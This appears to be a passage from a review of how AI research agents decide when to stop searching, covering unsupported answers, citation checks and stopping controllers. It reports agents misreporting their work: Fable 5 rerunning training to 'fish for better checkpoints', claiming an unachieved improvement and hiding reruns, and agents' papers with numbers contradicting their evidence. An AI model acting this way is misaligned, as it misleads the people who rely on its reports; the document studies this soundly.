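The rule raised Sonnet 5's success rate with the failing tool from 40% to 51%. Across all six conditions, the gain was only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Stronger models may need this rule less, but a test of one model on 100 questions is too small to establish that.

Longer reasoning didn't fix the problem. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions when the tool never worked, up from 11%. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before getting any real result. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled the cost of a correct response, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

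Training a model to search wasn't enough to make it stop at the right time either. With a search tool that never worked, Search-R1 answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole search budget on 45%. It was no more likely to answer after a longer run of failed searches.

### What the rule can't fix

The main pattern held on 300 new questions and on a fact-checking task, so it probably isn't specific to one set of questions. But every agent searched a small, fixed collection, and the failures were artificial. Most of the models were small, and none was among the strongest of late 2026.

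The threshold of five also suits this test because any tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the recovery until after five failures, the rule stopped agents just before the tool began to work. The rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7% and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. A developer would have to choose the threshold from data on how the real tool fails.

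A run of useless results is also a poor sign of whether the agent has enough evidence. If each search returns something useful but one fact stays missing, the count of useless results keeps restarting and the rule never applies. The rule can't make an agent keep searching either, so it wouldn't prevent one from answering the architects question after finding only Jørn Utzon's name.

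## What goes wrong when the answer is written from partial evidence?

An agent that stops too early can avoid misleading its user by reporting what it didn't find. Often it writes an answer that looks complete instead. If that answer contains claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support, it is an example of unsupported synthesis.

Suppose the agent has found that Jørn Utzon was born in 1918 and that Frank Gehry designed the museum, but has not found Gehry's birth year. The model that writes the answer may fill in 1929 from memory and correctly answer that the two architects were born 11 years apart, or it may fill in 1930 and wrongly answer 12. It may also report the facts it has and state that Gehry's birth year is missing.

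A benchmark that scores only the final answer gives the first reply full marks, as it would for an agent that found all four facts, and gives the other two replies zero. In an invented example, one agent finds all the evidence for 70 of 100 questions, answers those correctly and says what is missing for the rest. Another finds all the evidence for only 40, answers those correctly, and guesses on the other 60, getting half of them right. Both score 70%, but the second agent's user receives 30 wrong answers and 30 correct but unsupported ones, and all 60 look like the 40 it researched.

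### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated search errors from writing errors by first classifying the text that the model received. They call the text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer has to be of the right kind, such as a place if the question asks for a birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. A page that wrongly gives Gehry's birth year as 1930 would therefore be sufficient for a question about when he was born, even though the resulting answer would be wrong. Because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer, it can be used in a live loop.

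The text must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille would settle it.

Human annotators labelled 115 pairs of question and text by whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. Many of the texts were closely related to the question but insufficient. Given the definition of sufficiency and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the human labels. Joren and colleagues then used it to label 1,452 questions from three benchmarks. The text was insufficient for 23% of the questions in FreshQA, which supplies hand-picked sources, and for more than half of those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

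The table shows how five models from mid-2024 answered the questions that the annotators had labelled. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Insufficient text: right | Insufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 52 | 26 of 52 | 21 of 52 | 9 of 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 52 | 28 of 52 | 19 of 52 | 2 of 63 |
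| Gemma 2 27B | 5 of 52 | 29 of 52 | 18 of 52 | 16 of 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4 of 52 | 38 of 52 | 10 of 52 | 11 of 63 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 52 | 32 of 52 | 8 of 52 | 8 of 63 |

When the text was insufficient, the models declined to answer at least half the time, but they gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of the questions. On the larger benchmarks, they tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially on multi-hop questions. The models did not always answer correctly even when the text was sufficient.

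Retrieval also made the models less likely to decline. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no documents and 18.6% of questions when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Much of this drop is intended, since the documents often contain the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the presence of any text raises a model's confidence, whether or not the text helps answer the question.

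These models are now old, but in the 2026 tests by Xie and colleagues, models still declined to answer only about half the time unless their prompts included examples of declining. Those tests used unanswerable questions instead of insufficient documents.

### When is it worth declining?

A harness could decline to answer whenever the text is insufficient. On the 52 questions above, this rule would have blocked 21 wrong answers and five right ones from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is worthwhile for most purposes. It would have blocked only eight wrong answers and 12 right ones from GPT-4o, so for that model the rule is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

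Answering only when the text is sufficient would lose even more correct answers on MuSiQue, where GPT-4o answered 61% of the questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these questions needed only a yes or no, so a guess had an even chance. In other cases the model remembered the missing fact, or the text supplied one step and the model knew the next. The automatic rater also made mistakes. A user who needs a source for every claim would lose less from the rule, since most of those correct answers had no adequate source.

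Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from these two signals, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk of error crossed a threshold. Developers can set a stricter threshold for medical questions than for questions where a wrong answer matters little. This method raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10% compared with using the model's confidence alone. It brought no improvement for Gemma on MuSiQue, because Gemma answered so few of those questions correctly.

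Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions. For 400 of these, which had insufficient text, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The trained model declined 2.2% of test questions, compared with 11.8% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%. Training on right answers alone had stopped it declining altogether, so the "I don't know" examples restored only a little of its earlier tendency to decline.

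### Citations that don't support the claim

A long report has no single answer to score, so its readers depend on the citations. A citation may not support a claim even when the claim is true, as when a report says that Gehry was born in 1929 but links to a page about his buildings. The source may contradict the claim, as when the report gives 1930 and links to a biography that gives 1929. A link may also lead to a page that doesn't exist.

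Some evaluations distinguish between types of sourcing error. The judge in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) labels each claim as supported, insufficiently supported or contradicted by its source. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, separates invented references from real papers cited for claims they don't contain.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as deep-research agents with web search. A program extracted each claim and its citation, then opened the link to check whether the page loaded. A model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. The table shows the share of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

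| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checked whether a few links worked would think these citations were much better than they are. But a failed fact check doesn't mean that the claim is false. The judge gave a zero whether the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it, or left the judge unsure, so the scores don't separate false claims from true ones with the wrong source.

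The method may also be too strict, because when a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any the agent hadn't meant it to cover. The study describes 130 research questions, but each model's rate of producing a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 questions per model.

Citations got worse when Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls from two to 150. GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the model has more sources to keep apart and attaches facts to the wrong ones. An agent that makes two tool calls can't cite many pages, so the starting scores probably come from small samples, but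 GPT-5.4 had already fallen to 45.9% at ten calls. Searching too much can therefore damage the answer as well as waste money. Roh and Han found the opposite on short HotpotQA questions, where forcing a small agent to keep searching improved its answers, but that agent didn't have to match facts to dozens of sources.

Other benchmarks report different rates. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that citation accuracy on 100 PhD-level research tasks ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on how people used Perplexity's research product, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These studies used different questions, systems and scoring rules, so the figures don't show whether citations are getting better or worse.

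An unsupported sentence can also originate before the final writing step. In many systems, the writer sees only notes from the agents that read the web pages. Annotators following the guide in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore check whether each sentence is faithful to the plan, the research notes and the list of verified sources. If a research agent wrongly records that a page gives Gehry's birth year as 1930, the writer can copy the note faithfully and still be wrong, so improving the writer wouldn't fix the error.

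### What research agents say about their own experiments

Agents that run experiments can also misreport the evidence they produce. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can discover a new way of training language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong starting method and 3,000 hours of GPU time each. It compared their results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen.

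Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for slower training. Fable 5's method achieved none of it, though Fable 5 claimed an improvement in its write-up. When they made little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Choosing the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a method with no effect will score about 1.5 points above the average. That score is real, but the reader needs to know about the other nine runs. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye add that both agents overstated the novelty of what they had done and barely acknowledged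 earlier work, although their own reasoning showed that they had drawn on it. This evidence comes from only two agents on one task, but it shows that an answer can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true.

*Into the Unknown*, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, has a much broader scope. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed the research problems and set the conditions that a good paper must meet. Of the 135 papers the agents submitted, 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety didn't match their code, and 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Only two presented hard-coded results as though the agent had computed them.

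One failed item was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 papers that failed weren't necessarily worthless. On average, the agents passed between 54% and 98% of the integrity items. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, so its grading may have been biased towards its own work. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again. It passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six, but it also rated the OpenAI agents' papers as the cleanest.

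Weak self-checking was the most common problem in the runs themselves. *Into the Unknown* inspected 64 runs and found it in 58. Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of kernels (a kind of mathematical function) at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then built a completeness check from the launch program's list. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. It couldn't detect runs missing from the list, just as a replanner can't detect missing steps if it compares its results with a plan it has already shortened.

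In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its method had missed its targets but still wrote the paper, reporting the shortfalls. *Into the Unknown* counts this as giving up too soon. The outcome is still much better for a reader than Fable 5's, because the gap is visible.

### Invented numbers or misplaced ones?

The failed integrity checks don't show whether the agents made numbers up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, of which 211 were results and the rest were settings or extraction errors. They found no adequate source for 53 of the results. Of those, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but were reported as something else, such as the result of a different experiment or an average when they came from a single run. The other six didn't appear at all. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real numbers.

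The researchers' own control test weakens this conclusion. They altered the final digits of reported values to make them wrong, and 88% of the altered values still matched some number in the files, so an invented number would often look like a misplaced one. Some of their examples are clearly misplaced numbers, such as a standard deviation reported as an error rate. Others could be coincidences, such as an overhead of 1.57 whose only match was the number of seconds a step took.

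This also means that searching the files for a reported value is a poor check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program compares the words around the number in the paper with the label beside it in the file. It approves the number only if the words overlap enough and the true value matches better than ten slightly altered ones. In one paper, it approved an entropy of 0.8749 because the matching file entry was labelled as entropy. In another, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the program did not approve it because the best match was a configuration setting.

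Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers the program approved. But the program approves only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others are traceable too, so a harness should send those for review rather than delete them as false. Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised nearly all the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the program.

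### Keeping the gap visible

These checks run after the agent has written its answer. A loop can also record its gaps as it works, as TRACE does with its list of remaining gaps, or stop with an explicit failure message, as OceanMind does. HTN-Orchestrate, the system by Deng and colleagues that waits for earlier results before splitting a task further, builds the distinction into its plan. Every subtask has a status, such as pending or completed, and a separate outcome:

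- **Resolved:** positive evidence supports the complete answer.
- **Exhausted and unresolved:** the agents have tried the available routes, but a decisive fact is still missing.

In the architects example, the search for Gehry's birth year would end as completed but unresolved. Later steps could still use what it found, and the results passed to the model that combines them would show that the subtraction lacks one of its numbers. Researcher agents also report each condition in the question as supported, contradicted or unresolved. If the budget runs out, the system writes up the evidence it has and lists the requirements it couldn't meet.

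Before the system replaces a failed plan, a model call extracts the facts worth keeping, and each fact must come with a source and a verbatim quote. Without this rule, a guess from the first attempt could become an established fact in the second. For example, "Gehry was born in 1929" would carry over only with a sentence quoted from a source. Code can check that the quote appears on the page, but the quote may still not support the claim.

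Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, HTN-Orchestrate answered 89.7% of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of hard web research, while a ReAct agent with the same model answered 73.9%. When Deng and colleagues stopped the system from building new plans, its accuracy on a sample of 200 questions fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, a difference of five questions. One of these asked for the third song on a music blog's list. The full system kept its partial findings, made a new plan and found the list, while the reduced version wrongly answered "Silent Night".

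None of the tests removes the outcome labels or the quotes, so they don't show how much either contributes. BrowseComp also gives no credit for admitting that a fact is missing, so a system that guessed each time would score higher on accuracy than one that reported every gap, even though the two could deserve very different levels of trust from users.

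## Which changes make a loop stop at the right time?

Developers can train a model to stop at a better point, give the decision to a separate controller, or set fixed limits in the harness. For research agents, the broadest evidence supports a controller that monitors what the searches return. Training has helped in narrower tests. Fixed limits add little overhead but don't check whether the agent's evidence is complete.

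### Training on pairs that differ in one exchange

An agent usually needs at least four searches to answer the architects question. A model trained on successful runs could therefore learn to stop after four searches without reading the results. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, designed training data that rule out this shortcut. Their main test was medical diagnosis, where one model questions a simulated patient and another decides when to stop. They built the data as follows:

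1. After every exchange in a conversation, have Llama-3.1-8B diagnose the patient 50 times and record the share of correct diagnoses.
2. Find an exchange after which that share rises by at least 50 percentage points.
3. Replace that exchange with a different question and answer, and keep trying until the share of correct diagnoses is below 30%.
4. Label the original history "terminate" and the altered one "continue".
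5. Have GPT-4o write a reason for each label, then fine-tune the stopping model on the histories, reasons and labels.

For the architects question, one history would end with a search that returns Frank Gehry's birth year, and the other with a search that returns a page about his buildings. Both contain four searches, so the model can't tell them apart by counting searches.

The stated objective is to maximise the expected value of γ*ᵗr*, where *t* is the number of exchanges before stopping, *r* is the quality of the answer, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts late answers. Suppose a diagnosis would be right 60% of the time after five exchanges and 80% of the time after eight. With γ at 0.95, the expected value is 0.46 for stopping at five and 0.53 for stopping at eight, so the model should wait. With γ at 0.9, stopping at five is slightly better. But the labels depend only on changes in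 diagnostic success, so changing γ wouldn't change what the model learns from them.

Liu and colleagues used CaRT to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B on 4,780 examples. They compared the CaRT model, the untrained model and an ordinarily fine-tuned one with a rule that stopped every diagnostic conversation at the given model's own average length. The diagnosis was right more often at CaRT's stopping points than at the rule's, while the other two models did about as well as the rule. On a separate set of dermatology cases, CaRT's lead was smaller and the other two did worse than the rule. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest where continuing means writing more reasoning, CaRT solved more problems than either alternative and used fewer tokens.

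These results fit the argument that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a shortcut, because a model that only counted exchanges would do no better than a fixed stopping point. Liu and colleagues also plotted how often each model chose to stop. The model with ordinary fine-tuning stopped more often as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said, while models trained on the pairs stopped most often just after the decisive exchange. These plots cover only three conversations, so the comparison with the fixed rule is stronger evidence.

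The value of the written reasons is less clear. Training with them improved the overall results, but the version trained without them was better at telling the paired histories apart, with 84.9% correct against 66.3% for the full version. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without reasons had overfitted.

The method also needs a sudden jump in success, but evidence for a broad research question may build up gradually. The jump also depends on which facts the diagnosing model can supply without a source. Those facts produce no jump, so a loop that needs a source for every fact would need different labels.

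### Learning what further searching is worth

CaRT teaches a model to recognise a good place to stop. In *Stop-RAG*, Park, Cho and Lee (2025) instead trained a small separate model to estimate how much better the answer could still get. They ran every training question for ten rounds of searching and had Llama-3.1-8B answer eight times after each round. The value of stopping after a round is the average score of its eight answers, and the value of continuing is the best average score after any later round. Later in training, the targets also use the small model's own predictions.

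In an invented run, the average scores after the first four rounds are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and later scores never exceed 0.9. After round 2, stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.9, but a controller that looked only one round ahead would stop because the score drops to 0.4 in round 3.

Park and colleagues argue that training a controller only on the quality of the current answer can mislead it. An agent may have every fact it needs but answer badly because irrelevant pages distract it. The low score would then lead the controller to fetch more pages.

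| Stopping method | MuSiQue: rounds | MuSiQue: exact match | 2WikiMultihopQA: rounds | 2WikiMultihopQA: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten rounds | 10.0 | 34.5% | 10.0 | 64.9% |
| Prompted model decides | 7.6 | 34.2% | 5.0 | 64.9% |
| Stop-RAG | 8.6 | 36.8% | 5.1 | 68.2% |

Stop-RAG searched slightly longer than the prompted model and found more of the needed documents. The gains were much smaller with CoRAG, whose model had been trained for a fixed number of rounds. There, Stop-RAG added at most 0.6 points, and on HotpotQA it lost 0.3. When Park and colleagues trained the controller on plain stop-or-continue labels instead of value estimates, its MuSiQue score fell to 33.3%, below the score for always searching ten times.

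These values include no penalty for searching, so Stop-RAG optimizes for better answers and saves searches only as a side effect. The value of continuing is also too optimistic, because it assumes stopping at the best later round, which a live controller can't identify in advance. A stopping threshold tuned on separate questions may correct for some of this optimism.

A controller needs to be right at every round, since its first decision to stop ends the run. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, trained a 2-billion-parameter judge to monitor Search-R1. On 800 HotpotQA questions, the judge cut searches by 3.7%, and exact match fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. It stopped 69 runs early, and in 27 of them the evidence didn't yet produce the right answer. In an earlier test, a judge trained on yes-or-no labels got better at ranking good stopping points above bad ones, but exact match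 fell from 36.5% to 31.5% because the judge stopped runs too readily.

### What rewards for correct answers fail to teach

Reinforcement learning can change when the agent itself stops. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts each question several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose it attempts the architects question five times, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attempt that guesses the right answer, 11, after a single search scores 1. If all five attempts are right, one that took four searches scores the same as one that took 40, so the model learns nothing about when to stop. If all five are wrong, an attempt that found three of the four facts scores no more than one that never searched.

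Groups in which every attempt fails are a particular problem for weak models. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model three times on each of three rewards. The all-or-nothing reward for an exact match gave the worst results every time, even when they were scored by exact match. The other two rewards gave partial credit for overlapping words, which separates more attempts from one another but still doesn't reward an agent for stopping when its evidence is complete.

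Search-R1 was trained on exact match alone, and it often searches too long. In a sample of 200 questions, Luo found that 27.3% of its searches came when it could already have answered correctly from the evidence it had. On ten of the questions, the agent would have been right if it had stopped earlier, but it ended with a wrong answer. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes a GRPO-trained agent that reached the right answer, kept going for four more turns and overwrote it.

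A flat penalty for every search would discourage unnecessary searches, but it would also encourage agents to give up on hard questions. *SAAS* (2026) avoids this by penalising extra searches only in correct attempts, where "extra" means beyond the number used in the shortest correct attempt. If the correct attempts at a question took four, five and nine searches, their penalties would be zero, one and five units. Wrong attempts get no search penalty, so an agent can't reduce its penalty by giving up early. However, the shortest correct attempt may have been a lucky guess, in which case more careful attempts are penalised for checking.

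Huawei Cloud's *SearchArt* (2026) trains an agent with a reward for run length. With a limit of 100 turns, a run earns the full reward if it takes 20 to 70 turns, and a penalty if it takes fewer than 10 or more than 80. After training, the average run length on BrowseComp rose from 34.1 to 37.6 turns while the median stayed at 20, so most of the extra turns were in runs that were already long. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.1%, but the training had several other parts, so it is unknown how much the length reward contributed.

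The length reward doesn't depend on the evidence the agent has found. An agent that found all four facts about the architects and answered in four turns would get −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1, before weighting. This may do little harm on SearchArt's search questions, whose example runs took 20 to 149 turns, but on easier questions it would train agents to keep searching after they have enough evidence to answer.

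Shorter runs aren't always an improvement. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning shortened an agent's runs by making it more likely to answer without checking every condition. But some of the shorter runs had stopped too early, when the reasoning got difficult. On a question that required arithmetic with sports statistics, the agent kept searching for a ready-made total instead of calculating it from the evidence it had, and then stopped.

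### A controller that watches for new documents

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, tested seven research agents with a limit of 100 rounds per question. At each round, they copied the run and had the agent answer immediately in the copy. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, four agents came close to their final accuracy after several rounds but kept searching. As runs went on, agents increasingly retrieved pages they had already seen.

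The researchers built a controller, RAAC, that takes four measurements after each round:

- document novelty, the share of retrieved documents that are new to the run, so one new page out of five gives 0.2
- query similarity, or how close the latest query is in meaning to the previous one
- coverage, the share of the question's requirements that the evidence meets, with a partly met requirement counting as half
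- similarity between the latest query and the original question, which shows whether the search is drifting off topic

Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the measurements to choose whether to continue, intervene or stop. It should continue while searches bring in new documents and intervene if novelty has been falling for several rounds. In an intervention, another model call criticises the search and writes a very different query. Claude should stop only when novelty has stayed near zero for many rounds and several interventions have failed. The prompt gives no numerical thresholds.

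| Agent on BrowseComp-Plus | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with RAAC | Searches alone | Searches with RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
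| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |

AgentCPM-Report tended to stop too early, and RAAC made it search more, so the controller can counter both stopping too early and stopping too late. RAAC's model calls added about 10% to the time an agent spends on a question, which is small compared with the time it usually saved by avoiding searches.

Better stopping explains only part of the improvement. Five of the agents ran on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so they also got queries written by a stronger model. ReAct and WebWeaver already used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still gained about 3.5 points each, though only WebWeaver's gain was statistically significant. In one run, Tongyi DeepResearch spent 89 rounds looking for an actress who had been prosecuted over a play and found no relevant documents. With RAAC, the agent received a suggestion to look at Greece under its military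 junta and had the answer in 13 rounds.

Novelty was the most useful measurement. Without it, WebWeaver's searches fell to 25.6 per question and its accuracy to 43.2%, so the controller was stopping runs too soon. Coverage helped on BrowseComp-Plus, where the requirements are explicit in the questions. On two other collections, where a model had to write the list of requirements, RAAC generally did better without the coverage measurement. HALT, Roh and Han's check that stops a run only when the evidence supports each required claim, had similar trouble with generated lists.

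Few new documents can also mean that the agent is about to finish. In one run the agent had found the right short film, "Lipstick", and was making a last check when the controller stopped it. The agent's final response didn't name the film, although the agent had answered correctly without the controller. On a question about the actor Edward Norton, the controller instead let the agent run about 30 extra rounds looking for a film director's university, which no document in the collection mentioned. On NeuCLIR, a collection of news in several languages, RAAC halved AgentCPM-Explore's searches, but the share of relevant documents it found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%.

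### Reopening a run the agent has ended

RAAC acts while the agent is still searching. The loop in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) can act after the agent has stopped. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. An outside program starts the agent, waits until its result files are complete, and sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, which is another model call. Depending on the verdict, the program does nothing, sends the agent a correction or reopens the run with new instructions. The run isn't over until the program records it as finished.

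The loop rejected early stops in two logged runs. In one, the agent had settled on a candidate whose score was within random variation of the starting model's, and the loop made it do more work. In the other, the loop sent the agent back to try combinations it had skipped. The extra search found nothing better, so the final answer was still to keep the starting model. That can be a sound result, since the agent had ruled out more alternatives, but the extra work didn't change the answer. Srinivasan and Paragiri report individual runs and don't estimate how often the loop helps.

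They argue that the judge must be outside the agent because an agent assesses its own work while trying to raise the score, and because a prompt has no effect once the agent has stopped. In their tests, adding a paragraph to the prompt didn't prevent early stopping. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the rule of answering after five useless results had more effect when the harness enforced it than when the prompt stated it.

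However, a judge outside the agent isn't necessarily independent of it. Srinivasan and Paragiri's judge runs on GPT-5.5, as the agent does, so it may miss the same problems. In one run, it did reject the agent's highest-scoring candidate because that candidate made predictions for boreal forests worse. But the judge was told to examine results region by region, and that instruction may have mattered more than its separation from the agent.

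SearchArt's agent has a Check tool that scores from 0 to 100 how well the evidence supports an answer. The agent may answer only if the score is above 90, and must otherwise keep searching or abstain. Here too, the checker may share the agent's mistake. If both mistake Peter Hall for the opera house's original architect, a wrong answer could score above 90.

### Minimum and maximum rounds

Fixed limits work even when every model in the loop is wrong. SearchArt's report-writing mode sets both a minimum and a maximum number of rounds. In this mode, the planner searches, updates an outline and reviews it for gaps. Between those limits, it finishes when the outline has sufficient coverage and evidence.

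Requiring a minimum number of searches keeps an agent from answering straight away. With a minimum of four, an agent couldn't stop after a first search that found only Jørn Utzon's name. But it could still run the same search four times, or run four sensible searches and miss Gehry's birth year. If the first page contained all four facts, the other three searches would be wasted.

A maximum number of turns limits a run that never ends by itself, such as the one at Funnel that repeated a query 254 times. It can't make the agent stop when it has enough evidence, and it cuts off hard questions as well as hopeless ones. About a tenth of SearchArt's BrowseComp runs lasted 99 turns or more, and some of those might have succeeded with more time.

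In Luo's 200-question sample, a fixed number of searches worked almost as well as Search-R1's own stopping. The agent answered 18.5% of questions correctly with no searches, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four. Its own stopping gave 46.5% with about 2.6 searches per question. Choosing the best stopping point for each question in hindsight would have given 51.5%, only five points more, so any larger gain in this test would have to come from better searches or better use of the evidence.

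### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Evidence | Extra cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRT's paired histories | Both | Beat a fixed stopping point in medical diagnosis; solved more AIME problems with fewer tokens | Building pairs, fine-tuning and a decision at every step | Finds no pairs if success rises gradually; treats remembered facts as evidence |
| Stop-RAG's learned values | Both | 1.4 to 3.3 points above ten fixed rounds; little or no gain with CoRAG | Full-length training runs and a small model at every round | Puts no price on searching |
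| SearchArt's length reward | Both | Accuracy rose, but alongside other training | Reinforcement learning | Penalises quick, well-supported answers |
| Luo's trained judge | Over-searching | 3.7% fewer searches, 0.6 points lower accuracy | A model call at every round | One wrong "stop" ends the run |
| HALT's coverage check | Both | Fewer rounds with little change in accuracy on small question sets | A verifier that reads every new sentence | The list of claims may be wrong or incomplete |
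| RAAC | Both | On average 14 fewer searches and 3 points higher accuracy across seven agents | About 10% more time, before savings | Stops before the agent gives its answer, or keeps looking for a fact that isn't there |
| Search Discipline's outer loop | Premature termination | Rejected early stops in two runs, one of which kept the same answer | Judge calls and the reopened work | The judge may share the agent's blind spots |
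| Enforced rule after five useless results | Over-searching | Raised average success for all the agents tested | Three to five model calls per question | Stops just before a slow tool recovers |
| Minimum rounds | Premature termination | Not tested separately in these studies | Wasted searches on easy questions | The agent fills the rounds with useless searches |
| Maximum rounds | Over-searching | Three searches gave 46.0% on Luo's sample, against 46.5% for the agent's own stopping | Almost none | Cuts off hard questions before the evidence is complete |
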